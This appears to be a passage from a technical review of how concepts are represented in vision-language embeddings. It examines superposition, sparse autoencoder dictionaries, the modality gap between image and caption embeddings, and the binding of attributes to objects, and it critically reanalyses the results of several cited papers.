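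Interpreting an embedding's singular values requires knowing the concept structure. If captions share only three continuous concepts with their images, a 64-dimensional embedding that uses few dimensions may be correct. Singular values also do not reveal superposition. If 64 independent, equally variable concepts have directions spread evenly in 16 dimensions, their sums have 16 equal singular values, just like the sums of 16 perpendicular concepts.

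Collapse and superposition can occur together. If training leaves only eight of the 16 dimensions in use, the Welch bound for 64 concepts rises from 0.22 to 0.33.

### Correlated concepts

Elhage and colleagues mostly used independent concepts, for which overlap adds noise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that overlap can be useful when concepts are correlated. They trained the same kind of autoencoder to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the model reconstruct the other.

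They also trained models on 12 concepts whose correlations formed a circle. Models with fewer than six dimensions arranged the concepts' directions in a circle too. Models with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU filtered out the interference. With 12 dimensions, the directions were all perpendicular to each other. In the Wikipedia model, the months of the year formed a circle, and related words formed clusters when the layer was narrow.

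Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours this use of correlations. Filtering interference requires a direction of about unit length for each concept, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of concepts. Projecting correlated concepts onto their main shared directions requires a total equal only to the number of dimensions.

Overlap among related concepts can also have a recognisable overall shape. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, study it through the matrix $F = WW^T$, which stays the same if one reorders the concepts. They use a measure from Elhage and colleagues for the share of a dimension that each concept has to itself:

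$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Suppose that rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. Each hand sign has $D_i = 2/3$ and each side of the coin has $D_i = 1/2$, so the five values add up to 3, the number of available dimensions. The plane and the axis are eigenspaces of $F$ with eigenvalues 3/2 and 2, and concepts in different eigenspaces do not interfere. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when a toy model uses its full capacity, each concept lies in a single eigenspace.

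The proof covers only the autoencoding toy model, although one can calculate the same quantities for any weight matrix. The results of Prieto and colleagues and of *Emergent phases of superposition* also come from autoencoders, which must reconstruct every important concept. A contrastive model benefits less from keeping both of two correlated concepts, as in the example with animals and backgrounds.

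### Effects on probes, dictionaries and similarity scores

If an embedding is a sum of uncorrelated concepts along fixed directions, the R-squared values of the best linear probes for all the concepts add up to the number of dimensions in use. The average for 64 concepts in 16 dimensions is therefore 0.25, and no arrangement of the directions can raise it. The example from Shi and colleagues, in which two concepts shared one dimension and each probe reached 0.5, is a special case.

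A probe with a low R-squared can still be useful for detecting a concept, since it may rank most images with the concept above those without it. Correlations between concepts can also raise their total R-squared. If 64 concepts vary in only 16 independent ways, for example, 16 dimensions can be enough to recover them all. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" for overlapping concepts that a linear readout can still recover accurately.

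Sparse dictionaries can handle overlap better because they rely on few concepts being active at a time. With one concept active at strength 1 and an overlap of 0.22, a threshold of 0.3 keeps every wrong atom inactive. With eight active, interference typically reaches about 0.6, so a simple threshold makes many mistakes. An SAE may then combine concepts in one atom or fire on the wrong samples. Overlapping atoms aren't an error in themselves, since the true directions overlap too.

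*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests SAEs on 50 known concepts in 40 dimensions. The average similarity between atoms was still roughly lowest when the SAE activated as many atoms per sample as there were active concepts, so this similarity could help in choosing how many atoms to activate. But the Welch bound for this case is only 0.07, so the result may not hold when concepts overlap more.

Similarity scores have no threshold and no weights trained to avoid interference. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, point out that the dot product of two embeddings contains an unwanted term for every pair of different concepts. In the 64-concept example, if two embeddings each combine four concepts equally and share none, their 16 unwanted terms typically move the similarity 0.22 above or below zero.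 A single shared concept contributes 0.25, so a score near 0.25 could mean that the embeddings share one concept or none.

Park and colleagues trained a contrastive model on more than 100,000 images of neurons and report that SAE activations preserved the relationships in the data better than the original vectors did. This is weaker evidence than a test on planted directions would be, because the model had only an image encoder and the true concepts were unknown.

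## Sparse dictionaries tested on planted image and text embeddings

Dhimoïla and colleagues used planted directions for both images and text to test whether a sparse autoencoder learns a single atom for a concept that images and captions share, or one atom for images and another for captions.

### How the planted pairs are built

In each pair, the image embedding contains one atom that belongs only to images, and the text embedding contains one that belongs only to text. Both also contain the same 19 shared concepts, all at the same strength. The generator adds up the 20 active atoms of each embedding and scales the sum to length one.

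A shared concept can have different directions in images and text. The generator can mix the concept's common direction with an image-only direction for images and a text-only direction for text. The setting $c_{\text{atom}}$ controls the cosine between a concept's image and text directions, and $c_{\text{pair}}$ controls the average similarity of matching embeddings. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose $c_{\text{pair}}$ so that the planted similarities resembled those of CLIP embeddings of LAION images and captions.

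In the first of two experiments, $c_{\text{atom}} = 0.999$, so a shared concept has practically the same direction in the image and text embeddings, and the right dictionary has one atom for it. In the second, $c_{\text{atom}} = c_{\text{pair}} + 0.1$, and the two directions differ so much that the right dictionary has an atom for each.

The dictionary sizes are multiples of a number $k$, with $k$ image atoms, $k$ text atoms and $4k$ shared concepts. Counting two versions of every shared concept gives $10k$ atoms, and counting the common and extra directions separately gives $14k$. The paper's appendix swaps these two totals. The appendix does not give $k$ or the number of dimensions, so it is unclear how much the atoms overlapped.

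### Equal energy in both modalities

The method rests on what Dhimoïla and colleagues call the Iso-Energy Assumption. An atom's energy is its average squared activation, and a shared concept should have the same energy in images as in text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\left[z_k^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[z_k^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of atom $k$. If "blue" is active in 2% of images at strength 0.5, its energy is 0.005, and it should also be 0.005 in captions. For example, "blue" could be active in 2% of captions at strength 0.5 or in 8% at strength 0.25.

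Incomplete captions can break the assumption even for a concept that both encoders represent. In the earlier calculation, each digit caption names one random attribute. A given attribute appears in one caption in five, where it makes up half of the embedding's squared length, so its average energy in text is 0.1. Every image embedding contains the attribute, but with an energy of only about 0.03. The attribute therefore has about three times as much energy in text as in images, although its direction is the same in both.

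### Matching pursuit and the alignment term

The autoencoder finds the active atoms one at a time, a procedure known as matching pursuit. It starts with the whole embedding as the remainder $r$ and repeats three steps, once for each atom it may use:

1. Pick the atom $d_i$ with the largest $\lvert d_i \cdot r\rvert$.
2. Set its activation to $z_i = d_i \cdot r$.
3. Subtract $z_i d_i$ from $r$.

Matching pursuit helps when atoms overlap. If atoms A and B have a cosine of 0.8 and an embedding contains only A, at strength 1, computing both dot products at once would give 1 for A and 0.8 for B. Matching pursuit picks A and subtracts it, which leaves a remainder of zero, so B stays inactive. But nothing discourages near-duplicate atoms. When Dhimoïla and colleagues trained such a dictionary on CLIP, its two most similar atoms had a cosine of 0.99.

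The aligned version of the autoencoder adds a term to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \beta L_{\text{align}}, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{z_i^{I}\cdot z_i^{T}}{\lVert z_i^{I}\rVert\,\lVert z_i^{T}\rVert}$$

Here $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the reconstruction error, $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $z_i^I$ and $z_i^T$ are the lists of activations for image $i$ and its caption. The added term is minus the average cosine between these lists. The cosine is zero if an image and its caption activate different atoms, and it rises as they share more of them. Requiring each image and its caption to activate the same atoms is stricter than requiring equal energy, which concerns averages over a whole dataset.

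The weight $\beta$ is about $10^{-4}$. In tests on CLIP, lower values had almost no effect. Above $10^{-3}$, the autoencoder learned atoms that were active on every sample. Such atoms make all the lists similar without representing any concept.

### What the autoencoders recovered

Dhimoïla and colleagues compared the learned dictionaries with the planted ones using two metrics. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the learned atoms are from the true atoms under the best overall matching, so lower is better. Matching accuracy pairs learned atoms with true atoms one to one and averages the cosine similarity between their activation patterns across samples, so higher is better.

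| Experiment | Measure | Standard autoencoder | Aligned autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal energy fails | Distance | 0.197 | 0.185 |
| Equal energy fails | Matching accuracy | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Equal energy holds | Distance | 0.396 | 0.184 |
| Equal energy holds | Matching accuracy | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The alignment term made a large difference when the assumption held. It did little harm when the assumption failed, and did not cause the autoencoder to learn spurious shared atoms. R-squared was at least 0.99 in every case, so reconstruction would not have revealed these effects.

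One likely reason the standard autoencoder did worse when each concept had a single direction is that the data then allow two equally good solutions. One shared atom can represent a concept in both images and captions, but two copies of that atom, one for images and one for captions, work just as well. When the image and text versions of a concept differ clearly, the autoencoder needs a separate atom for each to reconstruct the embeddings. The autoencoder had room for the copies because Dhimoïla and colleagues gave it as many atoms as the planted dictionary, at least $10k$, and only $6k$ planted directions had a noticeable effect on the data. Since both solutions have the same reconstruction error, even a weak alignment term can determine which one the autoencoder learns.

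The shared concepts also made up less of each embedding in that experiment. If different concepts are roughly perpendicular, the shared ones account for a fraction $c_{\text{pair}}/c_{\text{atom}}$ of an embedding's squared length, and the single-modality atom accounts for the rest. If $c_{\text{pair}} = 0.3$ and $c_{\text{atom}} = 0.4$, the 19 shared concepts account for 75%, or about 4% each. Raising $c_{\text{atom}}$ to 0.999 lowers their share to 30%, or about 1.6% each. The drop from 0.83 to 0.29 therefore has at least two possible causes. The comparison between the standard and aligned autoencoders is easier to interpret, because within each experiment they trained on the same kind of data.

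The aligned autoencoder's matching accuracy of 0.52 is an average cosine between learned and true activation patterns, not the share of concepts it found. With equal numbers of images and captions, an atom that tracked a shared concept perfectly in images but was never active on captions would score $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The autoencoder's average was lower, so splitting concepts by modality cannot be its only error. Its atoms were as close to the true ones as in the other experiment, which suggests that many had roughly the right direction but were active on the wrong samples.

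Another possibility is that the average includes the extra image-only and text-only directions. At $c_{\text{atom}} = 0.999$, these are about a thousandth as strong as the concepts they modify, so no autoencoder limited to 20 atoms could be expected to find them. Dhimoïla and colleagues report only one average over all atoms, so it is unclear whether the errors concern the shared concepts.

No encoders were trained on the planted concepts, so the results do not show whether contrastive training would produce sparse sums of atoms. The planted pairs are also tidier than real ones, because every caption contains all of its image's shared concepts at the same strength.

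### Shared and single-modality atoms in six pretrained models

Dhimoïla and colleagues next trained both autoencoders on LAION embeddings from six pretrained models (two sizes each of CLIP and OpenCLIP, plus SigLIP and SigLIP2). The true atoms in these real embeddings are unknown. The researchers counted an atom as shared if between 5% and 95% of its energy came from images, so an atom used mostly for images could still qualify.

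In the aligned dictionaries, most atoms were shared and had moderate energy. A few single-modality atoms had very high energy. The text atoms among these were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and were never active together. About nine captions in ten activated one of them, so as a group they behaved much like a constant offset for text. Other single-modality atoms were more specific, responding, for example, to badly cropped images or to captions that listed names.

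In Dhimoïla and colleagues' measurements, shared atoms carry most of the alignment between images and captions when the aligned autoencoder is used, although the researchers claim that these atoms carry all of it. They calculated how much each pair of atoms, one active in an image and one in its caption, contributed to alignment. They then divided the contribution of pairs with at least one shared atom by that of pairs with none. For CLIP, the ratio was 0.33 with the standard autoencoder and 4.2 with the aligned one, which leaves about 19% of the alignment to single-modality atoms. For SigLIP2, the ratio with the aligned autoencoder was 1.5, which leaves about 40%.

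The baseline, a standard matching pursuit autoencoder, was also weak. On CLIP, it had the lowest ratio of the five unaligned types tested. With larger dictionaries and 50 active atoms, a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, matched the aligned autoencoder at a ratio of 2.7 without any alignment term.

### Removing the single-modality atoms

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested what the single-modality atoms do by rebuilding the embeddings from the shared atoms alone. For CLIP on LAION, this reduced the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding from 0.72 to 0.04.

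They also used a stricter test that measures how far each embedding is from its tenth-nearest image and uses this distance to tell captions from images. Removing the atoms lowered the test's accuracy from 100% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Subtracting each modality's average embedding, a simpler correction, left the accuracy at 99%. The relative modality gap (RMG) used in the digit experiments fell only modestly when the atoms were removed, from 0.52 to 0.41. Images and captions now occupied similar regions, but an image was still far from its own caption.

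Dhimoïla and colleagues report that this closes the gap without harming performance. The table shows how often the correct match ranked first among 256 candidates on MS COCO, averaged over both search directions.

| Model | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from all atoms | Rebuilt from shared atoms | Rebuilt from all atoms, averages subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71% | 53.4% | 43.0% | 55.1% |
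| CLIP, larger | 74% | 56.6% | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 77% | 61.7% | 57.5% | 61.2% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 81% | 67.8% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| SigLIP | 81% | 63.6% | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 81% | 63.6% | 60.0% | 62.8% |

Removing the atoms lowered every model's score by at least three percentage points, in addition to a larger drop from the reconstruction itself. The claim fits the LAION results better. Scores there changed by less than two points for five models, although the smaller CLIP model's score fell from 88.2% to 76.0%. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs hardly changed.

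Their theoretical argument concerns rankings. Write the embedding of a query, such as an image, as $v = \gamma + \omega$, where $\gamma$ is shared content and $\omega$ is specific to its modality. Its scores for two candidate captions $y_i$ and $y_j$ differ by

$$v\cdot(y_i-y_j) = \gamma\cdot(y_i-y_j) + \omega\cdot(y_i-y_j)$$

Removing $\omega$ preserves the ranking if the $\omega$ term is zero. The term is always zero when image-specific directions are orthogonal to both text-specific directions and shared content, because $\omega$ then has a dot product of zero with every caption. Otherwise, the order of two captions reverses exactly when the two terms have opposite signs and the $\omega$ term is larger in magnitude.

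The proof leaves the candidates unchanged, but the experiment removes atoms from both images and captions. That can change rankings even if everything is orthogonal, because cosine similarity scales each vector to length one. Suppose the shared parts of captions A and B have lengths 0.5 and 0.8, and an image's dot products with them are 0.30 and 0.40. B ranks first before the removal. Afterwards, the shared parts are scaled to length one, so the scores become 0.60 and 0.50 and A ranks first. This may account for some of the loss on MS COCO. Another likely cause is that some atoms classified as single-modality carry shared content.

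Schrodi and colleagues used a much cruder method, deleting raw coordinates of the embedding to close the gap, and this sharply reduced retrieval performance. A coordinate need not correspond to a concept, so the coordinates where images and captions differ most may also hold shared content. The deletion also leaves much of the difference between the modalities. When Dhimoïla and colleagues repeated it on CLIP, a linear classifier could still separate images from captions perfectly. After they removed single-modality atoms, the classifier did no better than chance.

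The shared atoms also help edit search queries. In the FashionIQ benchmark, each query pairs a garment photo with text such as "is not red but blue". Adding only the text's shared atoms to the image embedding made the queries harder to distinguish from real image embeddings. For SigLIP2, the accuracy of distinguishing them fell from 99% to 61%, while retrieval improved by about one point.

### Dictionaries that split by modality

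In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders, with no alignment term, on MS COCO embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, which is trained differently from the other three. Almost all of the activation went to atoms that were active only on images or only on captions.

This result did not depend on one particular training run. Five dictionaries trained on SigLIP2 from different random starts had an average similarity of only 0.16, but the similarity was 0.92 for the 512 most active atoms, which accounted for about 99% of the activation.

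Many of the single-modality atoms nevertheless had directions that hardly distinguished images from captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the threshold that determines which atoms are active. Suppose a "dog" atom typically scores 0.30 on images of dogs and 0.27 on captions about dogs, and an atom needs 0.28 to be among the strongest and so count as active. The "dog" atom will usually be active for the images and inactive for the captions, although its scores are nearly the same. An analyst who looked only at activations would conclude that the concept belonged to images.

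To find concepts that the dictionary had split, they looked for pairs of atoms that were active on matching images and captions and had similar directions. They scored each pair by multiplying a measure of joint activation by the cosine between the atoms, and called this the bridge score. For instance, an image atom for surfboards was linked to a cluster of related text atoms.

Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that such pairs help connect the modalities, while Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute the connection to shared atoms. In the planted experiments, the standard autoencoder recovered the atoms poorly even when shared atoms were the correct answer, so a split dictionary is weak evidence that the model itself stores a concept twice. The experiments do not settle the disagreement, because they used matching pursuit, and a BatchTopK autoencoder might have made different errors.

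### A dictionary made from words

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses a predefined dictionary instead of learning one. Its atoms are the CLIP text embeddings of 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from LAION captions, so every atom has a name from the start.

Rebuilding an image from text embeddings requires dealing with the modality gap. SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from each image and the average word embedding from each word, then scales the results to length one. With the corrected words as the columns of $C$ and the corrected image as $z$, it solves

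$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most weights at zero, typically leaving 5 to 20 words per image. Weights cannot be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Classification accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions all got worse when Bhalla and colleagues left out the correction for the gap.

The method assumes that an embedding is the sum of its concepts. To check this, the researchers placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to rebuild the combined image's embedding from the embeddings of the separate pictures. The best weights were close to one half each, as expected for an average, but the rebuilt embedding had a cosine similarity of only about 0.76 with the real one. For two captions joined together, the similarity was 0.88. CLIP embeddings therefore behave only approximately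 like the sums in the planted data.

SpLiCE kept much of CLIP's classification accuracy, but its reconstructions were often no closer to the original embeddings than those from random dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in the embeddings that is not about meaning. Dhimoïla and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Subtracting averages removed the offset between the modalities, but images and captions were still easy to tell apart. The remaining image-specific information may be hard to reconstruct from words. A fixed vocabulary also excludes concepts that have no short name. Adding the ImageNet class names, many of which are animal species, to the vocabulary significantly improved accuracy on ImageNet.

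### Sparsity during contrastive training

These methods all analyse embeddings after training, whereas Qin, Venhoff and colleagues changed the training in *Sparse CLIP* (2026). They expanded CLIP's output from 768 to 55,296 dimensions and applied a ReLU. In their main model, fewer than 1% of the dimensions were active for a given input, and most dimensions responded to both images and text. This was already the case after 1% of training.

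The ReLU probably explains much of this. When no value is negative, only dimensions active in both an image and a caption can add to their similarity, so an image-only dimension cannot help match them. But in a dictionary fitted to ordinary CLIP embeddings, an image atom and a text atom can add to the similarity if their directions are close.

The main sparse model classified images about as well as an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison, but it was worse at retrieval. On MS COCO, it ranked the right caption first for 59.9% of images, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of an image, while the captions often describe several. They caution that their findings about sparse models do not directly transfer to existing dense ones.

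## A sparse dictionary with named concepts on a toy digit model

In TEVI, Mahajan and colleagues trained a small CLIP model from scratch on digits with known attributes, then trained sparse autoencoders on its image embeddings. This setup has both an encoder and a list of the right concepts, whereas planted embeddings have known directions but no encoder, and pretrained models have no such list. TEVI (text-conditioned editing of visual representations) is meant to remove from an image embedding whatever a given caption leaves out, which is easiest if each atom stands for a single attribute.

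### The digit model

The images came from MAD, the set of coloured and deformed digits used in the experiments on incomplete captions. There were 1.44 million for training and 240,000 for testing. Each caption named the digit and a random three of the other five attributes (thickness, swelling, fracture, size and colour), so each of these five appeared in 60% of captions. In a batch of 128, about 0.7 other captions on average also fit a given image, so matching was more ambiguous than with full captions but much less ambiguous than with one attribute per caption.

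Both encoders had six layers, as in those experiments, and their shared embedding had 18 dimensions. To classify an image by colour, the researchers compared its embedding with the text embeddings of the seven colour words and picked the most similar. This method gave 100% accuracy for colour, 99.7% for size, 96.2% for swelling, 92.9% for thickness and 92.8% for fracture. The embeddings therefore contained information about all five attributes before any autoencoder was involved.

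### Twenty contrasts in 18 dimensions

The digit and the five attributes have 26 possible values in total, but these do not vary independently. Every image has exactly one colour, so an image that isn't any of six colours must be the seventh. A group of $n$ values therefore has only $n-1$ independent contrasts:

$$(10-1)+(3-1)+(2-1)+(2-1)+(2-1)+(7-1) = 9+2+1+1+1+6 = 20$$

An 18-dimensional embedding cannot hold 20 perpendicular contrasts, so some must overlap or be missing. If all values are equally common and the groups are independent, the earlier limit on linear probes caps the average R-squared at 18/20, or 0.9.

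This shortage is mild, because a readout of a two-valued attribute with an R-squared of 0.9 and normally distributed errors would still be right about 99.9% of the time. The model could also concentrate the resulting loss on a few contrasts, which may be why thickness and fracture have the lowest accuracy. But these two attributes are also harder to see than colour. Only a comparison with a model of 20 or more dimensions would distinguish the two explanations.

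### Atoms fixed in advance

The guided autoencoder has 26 atoms, one for each value, and Mahajan and colleagues set their directions before training. The atom for "blue" is the text embedding of the word "blue", scaled to length one. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(U(x-b)+c)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b$$

where $x$ is an image embedding and TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations. The columns of $D$ are the 26 fixed directions. Training changes only $U$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$, using the reconstruction error, so the autoencoder learns how strongly to activate each atom without seeing any attribute labels. Labels did have some influence, because the researchers also considered classification accuracy when choosing among settings.

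This could have failed for two reasons. First, the 26 directions lie in an 18-dimensional space, so many combinations can add up to the same embedding, and a good reconstruction could have used the wrong directions. Second, the words come from the text encoder, while the embeddings come from the image encoder. In pretrained models, Schrodi and colleagues found that text and image directions for the same concept matched only loosely, with average cosines of 0.38 to 0.46.

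The atoms nevertheless tracked their assigned values closely. The "swelling" atom showed the pattern of AUCs described earlier, including one close to 0 for "no swelling". An AUC that low is possible only when an attribute has two values. A perfect "blue" atom used to detect red would have an AUC of 5/12, or 0.42, because one in six non-red images is blue and scores higher than every red image, while the rest tie with the red images. For the three thickness values, the corresponding AUC is 0.25.

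An atom can have an AUC of 1 and still activate on images that lack its value, as long as these false activations are always weaker than its true ones. The researchers chose $K=12$, but every image has exactly six values, so if all 12 activations are above zero, at least half of them belong to values the image does not have.

### Deleting thickness

In the editing test, deleting the three thickness atoms and rebuilding the embeddings from the remaining atoms reduced thickness accuracy to near chance but left accuracy on the other attributes close to its original level.

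The appendix gives exact numbers for a broader test, in which each image keeps only the atoms for the values its caption names. The table shows these numbers next to the results for learned atoms, which the next part explains. All figures are percentages, and those for edited embeddings are averages over five runs.

| Attribute | Chance | Original | Fixed atoms, named | Fixed atoms, not named | Learned atoms, named | Learned atoms, not named |
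|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 33.3 | 92.9 | 97.8 | 35.4 | 99.1 | 54.3 |
| Swelling | 50.0 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 50.2 | 98.3 | 57.0 |
| Fracture | 50.0 | 92.8 | 97.5 | 50.5 | 93.5 | 59.1 |
| Size | 50.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 60.7 | 95.2 | 57.1 |
| Colour | 14.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 34.2 | 96.3 | 22.6 |

(The appendix lists chance for swelling as 30%, but it must be 50% for two equally common values.)

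With fixed atoms, almost no information about thickness, swelling or fracture remained when the caption did not name them. Mahajan and colleagues describe the accuracies for all unnamed attributes as close to chance, but the 34.2% accuracy for colour is more than twice the chance level. Overlap between the remaining directions and the colour words can't explain this by itself, because it would favour the same colours regardless of the true colour, so some of the remaining atoms must respond to colour. An atom that is slightly more active for certain colours can still have an AUC near 0.5, and several such atoms together can reveal the colour.

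The near-chance results are also weaker evidence that thickness information was removed than they seem. The classifier compares embeddings with the same word embeddings that serve as atoms, so deleting the thickness atoms removes exactly the components it uses to detect thickness. The strengths of other atoms could still carry information about thickness. Training a new nonlinear probe on the edited embeddings would be a stricter test.

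The accuracies for named attributes have a different problem. When a caption contains "thickening", the edit keeps the "thickening" atom and deletes the atoms for the other two thickness values. This practically gives the classifier the answer, which would explain why accuracy on thickness rose from 92.9% to 97.8%, though less interference from other atoms could also have contributed. Editing a thickened digit with a caption that says "thinning" would distinguish these explanations, because the result should not look thinned if the information comes from the image.

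### Learned atoms and a mask from the caption

Ordinary captions don't come with a complete list of concepts, so the second version of the experiment let the autoencoder learn its own atoms. A small three-layer network then turned the caption's embedding $t$ into a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each atom:

$$\hat{x} = D(z \odot m) + b, \qquad m = \sigma(f(t))$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each activation by its mask value, $f$ is the small network and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Mahajan and colleagues kept the image encoder and autoencoder frozen. They trained the mask network and fine-tuned the text encoder with the contrastive loss, so that each edited image embedding would match its caption.

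Named attributes remained readable, but except for size and colour, the editing removed unnamed attributes less completely than with fixed atoms. Thickness kept about a third of its above-chance accuracy when unnamed, possibly because the mask only weakens atoms. A thickness atom at a tenth of its strength can still determine which of the three thickness words is nearest.

The researchers do not report which learned atoms, if any, correspond to the 26 values. The mask could suppress thickness by turning down a combination of atoms even if every atom mixed several attributes. The accuracies therefore show that a caption can control which attributes are readable, but not that the dictionary learned separate atoms for them.

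Editing also increased the similarity between digits and their captions, which the loss directly rewards. However, the digit experiment edited each image only with its own caption, so the mask could in principle encode the caption in the image embedding and make the pair match regardless of what the image showed.

Results on photographs suggest that this is a real risk. The test on photographs edits an image with each candidate caption before comparing the two. When training edited each image only with its own caption, a CLIP model ranked the right MS COCO caption first for 10.3% of images, down from 33.0% before TEVI. Also editing images with wrong captions during training raised this to 35.7%. Under that training, writing the caption into the embedding no longer helps, because it also makes mismatched pairs more similar.

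### Retrieval without the autoencoder

The experiments on photographs include a baseline without the autoencoder. The table shows how often the right caption ranked first for an image. DOCCI and IIW have long, detailed captions.

| Method | MS COCO | Flickr30k | DOCCI | IIW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 33.0% | 59.7% | 20.4% | 51.0% |
| Text encoder fine-tuned, no editing | 35.6% | 63.2% | 23.5% | 53.1% |
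| Editing without an autoencoder | 35.8% | 63.6% | 24.0% | 56.8% |
| TEVI | 35.5% | 64.5% | 24.1% | 55.8% |

Most of the improvement in retrieval came from fine-tuning the text encoder, and the autoencoder made almost no difference. Better retrieval is therefore not evidence that the atoms represent concepts.

The autoencoder made editing more selective. Mahajan and colleagues tested this by editing photographs to keep one object, such as a kite, using another, such as a truck, as a control, and then searching for similar photographs. On two of their three measures, the ranking changed in the expected direction for 52 and 45 of 61 object classes, compared with 30 and 29 without the autoencoder, about what chance would give. Both methods did equally well on the third measure. Editing reduced the control object's influence, but neither method moved photographs of the chosen object up the ranking.

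Atoms with higher mask values also mattered more for retrieval. On DOCCI, deleting the 32 atoms with the highest values lowered the share of correct first results from 24.2% to 8.6%. Deleting 32 random atoms lowered it to 15.6%, and deleting the 32 with the lowest values lowered it only to 22.9%.

### Naming atoms after training

The guided autoencoder reverses the order of an earlier method, which learns the atoms first and names them afterwards. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of web photographs. They named each atom after the word with the most similar text embedding, chosen from the 20,000 most frequent English words.

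No list of true concepts exists for those photographs, so people judged the atoms. Participants saw the images that activated an atom most strongly, then rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the atom's name fit. The atoms scored better than individual CLIP coordinates. Atoms whose directions were further from their assigned words were less consistent, and some consistent atoms had poor names. The study was small, with 22 responses about 15 atoms and nine coordinates.

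Results were less favourable on a set of photographs with 102 labelled attributes. Rao and colleagues divided the number of correctly predicted attributes by the number that were either predicted or present. The named atoms scored 18.3%, while CLIP scored 22.0% without the dictionary, by comparing images directly with the attribute words.

An atom can only be given a name that is in the vocabulary. Two atoms were named "bridge", but one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those two terms to the vocabulary, the atoms took them as names. When they removed "bridge" instead, the atoms were named "Prague" and "Lisbon". *Case Study: Interpreting, Manipulating, and Controlling CLIP*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, also reports many atoms with an obvious visual meaning that is hard to put into words.

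A causal test did support some of the names. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs where the background always matched the type of bird. The classifier used ten atoms, with names including "sparrow", "gull", "beach" and the less informative "clic". Keeping only the five atoms named after birds raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4% on test photographs where the background did not always match. Removing those five lowered it to 60.8%.

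Naming each atom after its nearest word gives even a meaningless atom a name, because some word is always nearest. In 18 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.45 with the nearest of 26 randomly scattered words, compared with about 0.09 in 512 dimensions. A cosine that looks convincing in a large model could therefore arise by chance in the digit model.

### Testing discovery on the digits

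Even with perfect data, a learned dictionary for the digits need not contain 26 recognisable directions. Suppose that each value adds its direction at strength 1. Since every image has exactly one colour, adding a vector $v$ to all seven colour directions and subtracting it from the offset $b$ changes nothing:

$$(b-v)+(d_i+v) = b+d_i$$

Setting $v = -d_{\text{blue}}$ makes the "blue" atom zero, so the dictionary can omit it, and a digit is blue when no colour atom is active. Doing the same in all six groups leaves 20 atoms, one for each independent contrast. This dictionary is also sparser than one with 26 atoms, because fewer atoms are active on average. The data fix only the differences between directions in the same group, so a missing "blue" or "no swelling" atom is not necessarily an error, and an atom's nearest word may be wrong even if the atom is active on exactly the right images.

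A discovery test should therefore match learned atoms to the 26 values by when they are active, using precision and recall, and allow one value per group to have no atom. The number of atoms and $K$ should be chosen without labels. Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* points out that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare how well autoencoders extract concepts, because each type has its own built-in assumptions about how concepts are structured. One such assumption is easy to check with the digits, because a dictionary with an atom for every value should have exactly six active atoms per image.

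The test would need several random starts and a comparison with the same autoencoder trained on the embeddings of an untrained digit model. Slant, or another handwriting change that captions never mention, could serve as a negative control if it is independent of the other attributes. Repeating the test with 12, 18, 20 and 32 dimensions would show whether overlap causes the errors. Researchers could also delete each matched atom and train a new probe to see whether the value it matched is still readable.

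## Linear probes and the binding of attributes to objects

Binding means encoding which attribute belongs to which object. Every MAD image contains a single digit, so detecting "blue" and "4" is enough to establish that the 4 is blue. In scenes with two objects, the generator also assigns a colour to each shape, and a model can detect every colour and shape correctly without encoding how they are paired.

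### Sums that lose the pairing

Suppose that an embedding is the sum of one vector for each concept in the scene. Then

$$v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{circle}} = v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}$$

so a red square with a blue circle has the same embedding as a blue square with a red circle. If the four vectors are perpendicular, linear probes can detect each concept perfectly. But no probe, however flexible, can find out the colour of the square.

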